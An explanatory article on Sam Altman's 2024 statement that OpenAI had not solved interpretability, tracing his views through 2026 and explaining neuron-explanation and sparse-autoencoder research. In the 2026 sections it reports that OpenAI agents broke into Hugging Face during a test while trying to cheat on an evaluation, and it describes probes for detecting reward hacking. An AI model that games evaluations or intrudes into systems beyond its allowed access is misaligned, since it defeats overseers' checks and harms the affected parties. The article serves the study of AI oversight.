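# Sam Altman's May 2024 remark that OpenAI had not solved interpretability

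## What Altman said in Geneva

On 30 May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Interpretability is research into why AI models produce the outputs they do. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, immediately asked whether OpenAI should then keep releasing stronger models. Altman thought it should. Journalists and campaigners have since quoted the remark as evidence that AI developers do not know how their systems work.

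Altman spoke at the AI for Good Global Summit, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, organises with some forty other UN bodies. The ITU reported more than 5,000 attendees (*AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, 2024). Thompson sat on the stage and Altman appeared by video link. In their 45-minute session they discussed subjects ranging from income inequality to the governance of OpenAI, and spent about three minutes on interpretability.

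### What there is to interpret

Programmers write the instructions that a word processor follows. Developers of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead write a program that trains the model. The program takes a stretch of text, has the model guess the next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can translate, write code and answer questions, and no person has chosen any of the numbers. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

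What grows is a neural network, which consists of simple computing units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that piece of text. The weights and constants are the model's parameters. They stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations change with every word. (Current models also have parts that carry information between words, but the arithmetic there is just as plain.)

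OpenAI's engineers can read every parameter and activation in their own models, but they mostly do not know what the numbers mean. By contrast, the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have explained what any number in it stood for and roughly what would follow from changing it. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, makes this comparison. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of human extinction from AI, so it is not a neutral source, but the contrast is fair.

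"Solving" interpretability could mean several things. The most modest is explaining a single output. By December 2024 the research lab Transluce had done this for a small model's answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Its researchers found that some of the activations that were strong during the answer were otherwise associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. When they suppressed the ones for dates and Bible verses, the model got the comparison right. Mapping a whole model, so that somebody could explain each of its parts as Deep Blue's builders could explain theirs, is a far larger job.

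A regulator might instead want to check one particular safety claim, such as that no wording of a request will get the model to give a recipe for a nerve agent. This could be done without a complete map of the model, but it would require good grounds for thinking that the unmapped part contains nothing relevant. Those grounds may be nearly as hard to get as a complete map.

### The exchange

The fullest text is Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a software-generated transcript of the recording that comes with a warning about its accuracy. It renders ChatGPT as "Chat2BT" and attributes one of Thompson's questions to Altman. But apart from small trims, the lines on interpretability match the quotations that other outlets took from a report in the Observer, and the wording elsewhere matches what Associated Press reporters quoted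 from Geneva. Readers can check the exact wording against AI for Good's video of the session on YouTube.

Thompson began by citing something Altman had told Patrick Collison, the founder of the payments company Stripe, in 2023, which was that he would worry less about AI if people could understand what goes on inside it. As an example, Thompson said that people would like a model to teach chemistry but not how to make chemical weapons, and would like this limit to be set "in the guts" of the model as well as at the interface. He asked Altman whether that was the right way to think about it and whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

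Altman began by saying that safety would require a whole package of measures, and that interpretability seemed useful and could work at many levels. He then said that OpenAI had not solved interpretability. Several lines of work excited him, but there was "nothing close" to a point at which everybody could go home. He also said that more understanding of the models would be better than less, and that it could help to "make and verify safety claims".

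Altman's denial was emphatic, and he also gave a view about how much not having solved interpretability matters. A company can lack interpretability and still claim to be reasonably safe if it is one component of safety among several, but lacking it is much worse if it is what would most change Altman's mind about the danger, as Thompson had suggested when introducing it. Altman did not say whether his view had shifted since 2023 or which sense of "solved" he meant.

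Thompson then asked whether, if OpenAI did not understand what was happening, that wasn't "an argument to not keep releasing new, more powerful models."

Altman's answer amounted to no, though he never used the word. He replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron, yet people know that Thompson can follow rules and can ask him to explain why he thinks something. Altman said there are other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's models was "extremely well characterized". He added that many people in the field, himself included, were surprised by how quickly developers had got such systems to be "generally considered safe and robust", but he did not say who considered them so.

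This answer shifts the discussion from a model's internal workings to its outputs. It relies on behavioural testing, which means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, and on the explanations a model gives when asked. Whether either is reliable enough for this purpose is an empirical question, and most of the useful evidence dates from after the interview.

A little later, Thompson asked why OpenAI kept making machines that seem human. Altman said it was a mistake to assume that they think like humans, and that he tried to regard the technology as "an alien intelligence". This view is in tension with the comparison to a brain. People trust one another's explanations partly because they have similar minds, and it is not obvious why an alien's explanation should earn the same trust.

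Thompson also asked what the biggest advance in interpretability had been so far. Altman pointed to work by a competitor, Anthropic, which had recently released a demonstration model built around a single feature, a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

The conversation then turned to safety spending. That morning Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, had proposed that AI companies spend a million dollars on safety for every million they spend on making models more powerful. Altman replied that he did not know what that meant, because much of the work on a model like GPT-4 serves both purposes. He compared it to designing an airliner, which should reach its destination and not crash on the way.

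### OpenAI in May 2024

Thompson extended the airliner analogy, saying that everyone in the room was now on Altman's plane and that two of the people most closely associated with its safety had just left. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had resigned that month. Jan Leike left a few days later and accused the company of letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products". The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to keep people in control of AI systems that might become smarter than they are. The company then disbanded the team, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024).

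Altman asked the audience to judge OpenAI by its actions and the models it had released. He also thought moving the Superalignment researchers closer to the teams doing related research would turn out to be good. He had made similar arguments all month. Nine days before Geneva, at a Microsoft event in Seattle, he defended OpenAI's technology as safe for widespread use, according to *OpenAI says AI is 'safe enough' as scandals raise concerns* (2024).

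On 28 May, two days before the interview, OpenAI (2024) had announced a new Safety and Security Committee of its board, with 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards. Altman was one of the four directors leading it. In the same notice, OpenAI disclosed that it had begun training its next frontier model. Thompson's question about releases therefore applied to an actual, stronger model, and Altman would help advise the board on that model's safety.

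### How the press told it

Keaten and Chan's Associated Press story, *OpenAI's Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit*, led with the questions Altman had avoided, about who oversees OpenAI and about a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's. The version that SecurityWeek carried does not mention interpretability. Keaten and Chan noted that The Atlantic had struck a product and content deal with OpenAI the day before. Readers may want to bear that in mind, though Thompson's questions about interpretability were not soft.

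Thompson asked Altman whether OpenAI had solved a particular research problem, and Altman told him plainly that it had not. The remark spread through the Observer, whose report other outlets picked up the following week, and the question changed as it spread. Futurism's *Sam Altman Admits That OpenAI Doesn't Actually Understand How Its AI Works* (2024) describes Altman as "stumped" by a question about how his company's models work internally. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), from the Philippine outlet Inquirer, also says he had no satisfactory answer when someone asked him how GPT works. The headline writers also chose the word "admits", which implies that he would rather have kept this quiet, but the transcript shows little sign of that.

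The Inquirer's article also omits the chemistry example, the credit to Anthropic and the words "nothing close". Leaving out those two words worked in Altman's favour, since they make the gap sound wider than the famous sentence does on its own. The article puts "safe and robust" before the comparison with the brain, reversing the order in which he spoke. An inserted "[are]" turns his surprise at how fast developers had got systems to be considered safe into a statement that they are considered safe, a small change since he evidently believed both. Futurism presented Anthropic's research as an example of what other companies were doing about the problem, although Altman had himself recommended Anthropic's work to the audience.

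For all that, the headlines are not false. OpenAI did not understand in any detail how its models arrive at their answers.

### Whether it was an unusual thing to say

Altman's remark was close to the consensus. On 17 May, thirteen days before the interview, the British government had published the interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 75 experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The report said that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate" because they train these models rather than program them.

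Attempts to understand models thoroughly had either worked only on toy systems, far smaller than the models people use, or been unreliable and needed major simplifying assumptions. Researchers had also documented "interpretability illusions", cases in which a technique suggests a misleading account of how a model works. The field had not settled whether an explanation must be in ordinary language or could be complicated mathematics, whether it must cover how training produced the decision process, or whether it must predict what the model would have done with a different input.

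Bengio's panel also used both of Altman's comparisons, but for a different purpose. Altman had mentioned the brain to show that people can live with not knowing how something works, and the airliner to show that safety belongs in the design as a whole. Language models have no equivalent of an aeroplane's blueprints, and the panel wrote that scientists understood general-purpose AI more as they understand brains or cells than as they understand aeroplanes or power plants.

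The panel had less confidence in testing than Altman did. It thought that trying a model on various inputs gives helpful spot checks, but that these often miss hazards and provide no quantitative guarantee of safety, which is hard to reconcile with "extremely well characterized". The panel was closer to Altman on interpretability. It thought the research might yield more with enough investment, but that it was still unclear whether looking inside neural networks would ever give sufficient assurance of safety. This view is compatible with something like Altman's package.

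In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed otherwise, telling the American president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model by its internal parts and how they compute), answered that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded under questioning that it was not true. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". In 2025 the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* quoted Altman's sentence in a piece on how little AI companies know about their own models, and reported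 that none of them disputed the point.

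## What Altman said before and since

Headline writers who used "admits" implied that Altman had retreated in Geneva from some earlier confidence. Another reading is that he repeated what he had been saying for a year, but had changed his mind about how much depended on interpretability. Interviewers have asked him about the subject often enough to test both readings. But his answers mix his views on how far the research has got with his views on how much the safety of AI depends on it, and he could have changed one without changing the other.

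### How far the research had got

The interview that Thompson cited in Geneva took place on 9 May 2023 at the Sohn conference, an event for investors. According to a machine transcript from AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company, Patrick Collison asked whether any discovery would change Altman's "P doom", his estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Altman brought up mechanistic interpretability and described what would follow "if we can get that to reliably work". When Collison asked whether enough interpretability work was happening, Altman said "No."

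Bill Gates also interviewed Altman for his podcast before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and released the conversation in January 2024. In excerpts in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*, Altman praised some "very good work on interpretability", referred to "the little bits we do understand", and said the scale of the models was vast. When Gates said he was pretty sure that people would understand the models within five years, and that this understanding would make them more accurate and more efficient to train, Altman replied, "A hundred percent."

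This is the most confident of Altman's earlier statements, and the best evidence that his Geneva remark was a retreat. Gates's five years, counted from the recording, end in 2028. But Gates had made two claims in a row, one with a date and one about the benefits of understanding, and Altman elaborated only on the second. He said that people in the history of technology have often found something that works without knowing why, and could make it much better once the science caught up. He probably did not mean to commit himself to a date.

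It is also unclear what Gates thought people would understand. He and Altman had been discussing how a model stores a creative work, and researchers might explain that storage without understanding most of the model. Even if Altman did accept the whole forecast, he could expect people to understand models by 2028 and still think they did not in May 2024. In his own analogy, AI was at the stage where things work but nobody knows why.

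Altman was more explicit at Harvard on 1 May 2024, four weeks before Geneva. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was studying how ChatGPT produces its outputs, he answered, "We're pursuing it. I don't have anything specific, like, we've cracked it," according to Harvard Magazine's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard*. He thought people could understand these systems "in important ways", but was not sure anybody could say exactly what every artificial neuron was doing.

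The reporter had also asked about academics, who have trouble studying ChatGPT because OpenAI does not publish its parameters. Without those, researchers can analyse patterns in the outputs but not the activations behind them. Altman replied that OpenAI gave some academic researchers the parameters of the base version of GPT-4, though Harvard Magazine noted that no public information about the programme was available.

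So the first reading is wrong about the state of the science. Altman's Geneva remark was new mainly in being short enough for a headline. The words "nothing close" were blunter than anything he had said at Harvard, but the substance was the same, and he had told Collison much the same a year earlier.

### How much depends on it

Altman's view of how much interpretability matters is harder to pin down, and here the second reading has more going for it.

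At the Sohn conference, Altman started with the weakness of the main alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI uses as part of its training. People judge a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This improves what the model does without revealing what has changed inside it. Altman thought the method was helpful but not the right long-term solution, and said, "I don't think we can rely on that."

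He went on to say that "what you really want" is to understand the internals well enough to point to "the circuit or the set of artificial neurons" where something is happening, and then adjust it so that the model's performance changes robustly. He thought that if this worked reliably, everybody's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall by a lot.

To do this, researchers would have to find the neurons responsible for a behaviour, change what they do, and show that the change holds for inputs nobody has tried. Transluce did a small version of the first two steps when it suppressed the activations behind a wrong answer about 9.11 and 9.9. The third is much harder. If another group of neurons can produce the same behaviour, a model that refuses to help with nerve agents in English might still help in Welsh or when the request comes as a poem.

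In Geneva, Thompson's paraphrase of all this mentioned "one neuron". Altman had told Collison about a circuit or a set of neurons, which is a taller order. Somebody could understand one neuron perfectly and still have no idea how to stop a model from helping with a weapon. (OpenAI had published a paper on explaining individual neurons on the very day of the Sohn interview, which may be how the phrase crept in.)

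Thompson also described interpretability as what would do most to change Altman's mind, but Altman had actually said that most of the new research between the present and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would move his estimate one way or the other. When Collison pressed him for something specific, he named interpretability and added that there was "a whole bunch of things beyond that". The package of safety measures he described in Geneva was therefore not a new idea, although in 2023 he singled out interpretability.

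Altman also wanted many more people doing technical work on AI safety. He complained that most people who say they are worried about AI safety spend their days saying so on Twitter. He said OpenAI was moving more of its own technical staff to safety work. He recommended that the philanthropists in the audience give grants to individuals and small groups, saying that a smart physicist could become a productive AI researcher in about six months.

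By January 2024, Altman's emphasis had changed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that he could not look into another person's brain to see why they think something, but that he could ask for their reasons and decide whether those sounded sensible. He expected AI systems to be able to explain themselves in the same way. He gave Thompson the same answer in Geneva more than four months later.

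Altman had earlier suggested to Gates that it would be easier to find out how an AI encodes a creative work than how a brain does, which is a reason for optimism about interpretability. This makes sense because researchers can record every activation in a model and rerun it as often as they like, which they can't do with a human brain. In Davos and Geneva, he instead used the brain to argue that people could manage without looking inside AI. Both points can be true, but if models are so much easier to inspect than brains, people's trust in uninspected brains is a poor guide to how much inspection of models to ask for.

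At Harvard, Altman went a little further and said of explaining every neuron, "I'm not even sure that's the right question to focus on." This may be consistent with what he told Collison in 2023. He wanted then to locate particular behaviours, and he could still want that while doubting that it is worth explaining every neuron. A robust fix would still need some assurance about the neurons nobody had mapped.

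Altman's tone on the importance of interpretability did change, from "what you really want" to something useful that OpenAI could release models without. But the change came before Geneva, and the different questions may partly explain it. Collison asked about the chance of catastrophe on the way to superintelligence, while Thompson asked whether OpenAI should stop releasing new models now.

The Sohn interview gives some evidence of what Altman would have told Thompson in 2023. Collison asked what an international agency for AI, which Altman favoured, should do first. Altman said that developers of any system above some threshold of computing power or, preferably, capability should submit to audits, give the agency full visibility, and pass safety evaluations before release. He did not propose that releases wait until somebody could explain the system, even though this was when he was keenest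 on interpretability. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier without being able to explain it.

This suggests a version of the second reading in which Altman never changed his mind. He may have thought throughout that tests were enough for the models of the day, but that superintelligence would call for looking inside the models. He does not put it that way in the transcripts and reports, and the view is convenient for someone with a model to sell. If he did hold it, he should have cared more about understanding models as they became more powerful.

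### Altman in 2026

Thompson interviewed Altman again, this time at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, for *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson*, an episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI dated 29 April 2026. Thompson began by raising whether people's understanding of AI was keeping up with its growing power.

Within a few minutes the conversation turned to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is the closest thing yet to what Altman imagined in Davos, because it sets out a model's steps in ordinary language for a person to judge. Its value depends on faithfulness, meaning how closely the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer.

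In September 2026, Altman sounded much less sure than he had in Geneva. At a G20 summit in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, he said that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*). He was speaking shortly before OpenAI released its Astra model, and a few weeks after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

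Altman suspected that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment is the work of getting models to do what people intend. That month he also backed a call for the industry to slow down.

Altman did not want anyone to base the case for caution on the break-in. His reasons were the speed of progress and the strength of the models. He also thought that things had gone better than people expected and that developers now had better tools, so he was not admitting that OpenAI had been reckless in 2024. Still, "unknown waters" is hard to reconcile with behaviour that is "extremely well characterized" unless, as Altman would presumably say, the models had changed so much in between that the old description no longer applied.

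Altman did not mention interpretability by name in any of this. Between Geneva and Chapel Hill, he changed in how confident he was that his company knew what its models would do, and in how willing he was to let safety work set the pace. Someone who had lost that confidence would have good reason to want to see how the models work inside, but he could also respond with more tests, tighter security or closer monitoring. OpenAI's actions that year are better evidence on interpretability itself.

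### The Goodfire talks

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, an interpretability startup whose backers include Anthropic. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were scrambling to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

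Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published on 17 September 2026, addressed this problem and used the Hugging Face break-in as its opening example. The agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, not to steal money or secrets. This was an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended.

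The researchers found a signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes to detect it in real time. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags possible reward hacking if the total passes a threshold. A probe can work even if nobody understands the rest of the model, so building one is far from solving interpretability. But a company that had just had such a summer would want one, because it may catch cheating that someone reading the model's outputs would miss.

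During the talks, Altman was particularly curious about the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable after all. In 2024 Altman had doubted that explaining every neuron was the right thing to focus on, so he may have been reconsidering, or may just have liked a surprising result.

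The sale did not happen. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. He leaves readers to decide whether that meant more useful to the world, worth more to its investors, or both.

The two companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November OpenAI announced that it would bring in four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main job is to monitor training runs, find faults and help with alignment.

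This is the strongest evidence since Geneva that interpretability had become more important to Altman. A company does not usually consider spending $5 billion on research it regards as optional. The evidence is not conclusive, since OpenAI might also have wanted Goodfire's staff, or wanted to keep them from a rival, and exploring a purchase is a smaller commitment than making one. But together with Altman's remarks in September, it fits the prediction fairly well. As the models grew stronger and harder to vouch for, he looked for people who could study their inner workings. The second reading therefore needs amending. Altman seems to have given interpretability less importance in 2024 and more again in 2026, while his account of the science barely changed before Geneva and has not obviously changed since.

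The agreement also falls short of Altman's pledge on 12 September, which followed a similar one by Anthropic, that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI decides what each assessor receives based on what the evaluation needs. This can include source code, training data and copies of a model saved partway through training. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but judged that it did not meet the pledge.

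Goodfire's part in it struck him as a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research, by contrast, will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Altman said in Geneva that understanding models could help to "make and verify safety claims". Goodfire's work should help OpenAI to make them, but how far anyone else can verify them will depend on what Goodfire publishes.

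## What OpenAI's research could show

OpenAI announced two large interpretability projects, one on 9 May 2023 and the other on 6 June 2024, a week after Altman spoke in Geneva. In the first, researchers tried to explain a model one neuron at a time. In the second, they looked for features because single neurons had proved hard to interpret. They published figures for both projects that give a fair idea of how far OpenAI was from understanding its models when Altman made his remark.

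### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by looking through examples themselves, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Nick Cammarata, whose later work at Goodfire interested Altman, was then at OpenAI and had the idea of getting GPT-4 to do it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried this on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that was small and dated by then.

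*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the method for a university class. The method starts with passages that activate a particular neuron. GPT-4 reads them along with the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short explanation, such as "words about trains". GPT-4 then predicts the activations from the explanation alone, and the score measures how well the predictions track the real values.

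Suppose the real activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 1 and 9, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 2, 7, 0 and 8. Call the real values a, with a mean ā of 3.6, and the predictions p, with a mean p̄ of 3.4. The correlation between them is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²) = 66.8 / √(81.2 × 59.2) ≈ 0.96

A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real values score about 0. In this invented example, GPT-4's prediction is exactly right only for the first word, but it scores well because it identifies the two words that activate the neuron.

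According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of these explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the neurons that GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting, and it could not explain many of the interesting ones well.

Even a high-scoring explanation describes only which text activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might make the next word start with a capital letter or might help to count sentences. The explanation also describes only a correlation, so it could fail on unfamiliar text. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who want to misuse a model will try such text.

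The scores were also too high for vague explanations. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well. Later in 2023, outside researchers tested GPT-4's explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the text that its explanation described, and whether changing the neuron had the effect that the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and were of little or no use for predicting the effect of changing a neuron.

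OpenAI hoped the method would improve as AI did. Explanations written by stronger models did score higher, though GPT-4's were still worse than people's. But the method also worked less well when the model being explained was larger. OpenAI eventually wanted to use the method to find safety problems before and after releasing a model, but thought it was still a long way from detecting something like dishonesty.

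### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

The low scores came partly from GPT-4's limits and partly from neurons that no short explanation fits. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example of a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For instance, four neurons can form six pairs, so a network could give each of six concepts its own pair. Each neuron would then help represent three concepts, which could be unrelated. One neuron's activity would not show which of the three was present, but the active pair would, as long as only one concept appeared at a time. With more neurons, the number of possible combinations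 becomes enormous.

If this is right, researchers should look for combinations. They can use the sparsity of concepts to search for them, since any one sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model represents.

### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) carried out this search on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They did the work in the interpretability group of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had disbanded by the time the paper came out. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted on his blog that Sutskever and Leike were among the nine authors.

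For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, GPT-4 passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Gao and colleagues took this list, x, from a point five-sixths of the way through the model. They then trained a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite x as a small number of active features and rebuild it from those:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

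x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line gives every feature a score. W_enc is a table of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. If k were 2 and five features scored 0.1, 3, 0.2, 1.5 and 0, TopK would keep only the 3 and the 1.5. In the second line, W_dec holds a pattern of numbers for each feature. In this example, the autoencoder adds three times the second feature's pattern to 1.5 times the fourth's, then adds b back to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

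The researchers don't specify what any of the autoencoder's features should mean. They hope that a network which must describe each x with only a few features will learn ones that people can recognise. They look at the passages where a feature is active to find out what it represents. For example, one of GPT-4's features was active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens. In networks this size, many features die, meaning they stop activating altogether. Without precautions, the share of dead features reached 90% in some of the group's experiments. They cut it to 7% in the largest autoencoder, a technical advance over Anthropic's version, in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

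To test how much of GPT-4 the features captured, the researchers then replaced x with the reconstruction x̂ as GPT-4 ran and measured how much worse it predicted text. With the replacement, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a measure common at the time. That measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the numbers in x to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that many people outside the field did not realise how badly autoencoders did, partly because of how papers reported the loss. Leo Gao basically agreed, replying that the usual score gives "misleadingly big numbers". Bushnaq also pointed out that this was the damage from one autoencoder at one layer. Tracing a computation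 through the model would require several at once, which could increase the damage.

Gao and colleagues ran three other tests. In one, they used 61 sets of labelled examples to check whether single features picked out things they expected GPT-4 to represent, such as the language or tone of a passage. The features did better than the raw numbers in x. In another, they removed features one at a time on GPT-2 small, and each removal affected a much narrower range of possible next words than removing one of the raw numbers did. Both results suggest that features are better units than the raw numbers.

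The results on explanations were weaker. The group used a program that needs little compute to describe when each feature of GPT-2 small is active, then tested the descriptions. For a feature related to pranks, 97% of the description's predictions were correct, but it caught only 56% of the real activations. For another feature, the figures were 6% and 5%. When the researchers rebuilt GPT-2's activations from these descriptions alone, the model did better than if they had explained only pairs of neighbouring words, but that is a weak baseline. The program could describe only very simple patterns, so a more capable one would presumably have produced better results.

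OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), described these limits. Many features were active with no clear pattern, and OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was correct. A full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features, at least sixty times as many as the autoencoder had. Even a full list of features at one point in the model would not explain how GPT-4 computes them or what later layers do with them.

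The announcement also compares AI with cars. Engineers can design, assess and fix a car using the specifications of its parts, but OpenAI said that it could not reason about the safety of neural networks in the same way. A week earlier, Altman had told Thompson that designing a safe model was like designing a safe airliner, whereas his own researchers used a vehicle to illustrate what AI developers lack. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because Altman was talking about how safety and capability go together.

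### The Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic's work, which Altman praised in Geneva, used the same kind of method. Its researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized model. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the features closest to it represented other things in San Francisco and California, according to a summary on the LessWrong page *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. The features responded to the same concept in different languages and in both text and pictures.

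For its public demonstration in May 2024, Anthropic set the bridge feature to an artificially high level, according to *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. In the equations above, this means fixing one entry of z at a large value, whatever the text, so that its pattern affects the rest of the model. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

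This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does, which a correlation between a neuron and some text can't establish. It also made the demonstration relevant to Thompson's question about putting limits "in the guts" of a model. But turning a feature up is easier than making a model unable to use a concept, which would also require finding every other way the model represents that concept.

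### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded within a year. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tried using them to detect harmful requests. The team had hoped that the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than a simple probe, but the probe did better, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

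That November, OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to understand. Its researchers forced nearly all the weights in some small language models to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They could then find the circuit for a simple task, such as deciding whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit still did the task after they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed without the circuit. The researchers understood these circuits almost as well as Deep Blue's builders understood their machine, but the circuits were only fragments of small models built for study. Training models this way takes much more computing power for the same ability, so it does not offer a way to explain GPT-4.

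Other researchers went back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons in ordinary language models are no larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. If so, one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder no longer applies.

### The argument over neurons in 2026

By Cammarata's account, the 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two.

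He thinks the field misread its most famous examples. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He argues that many other odd mixtures arise because neurons start responding to related things as they learn. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

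The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different tests, so the increase is less dramatic than it looks. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing". Under a loose enough definition, any neuron would count as interpretable.

His colleagues at Goodfire published stricter tests the following month. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer Qwen model and, like the 2023 team, used AI to write a description of each neuron. A second model could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so this test might not expose a description that confuses "stop" with "don't stop". In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with simulated ones. In the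 range where the neuron is most active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. This is real progress, because the 2023 explanations had little success on causal tests. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

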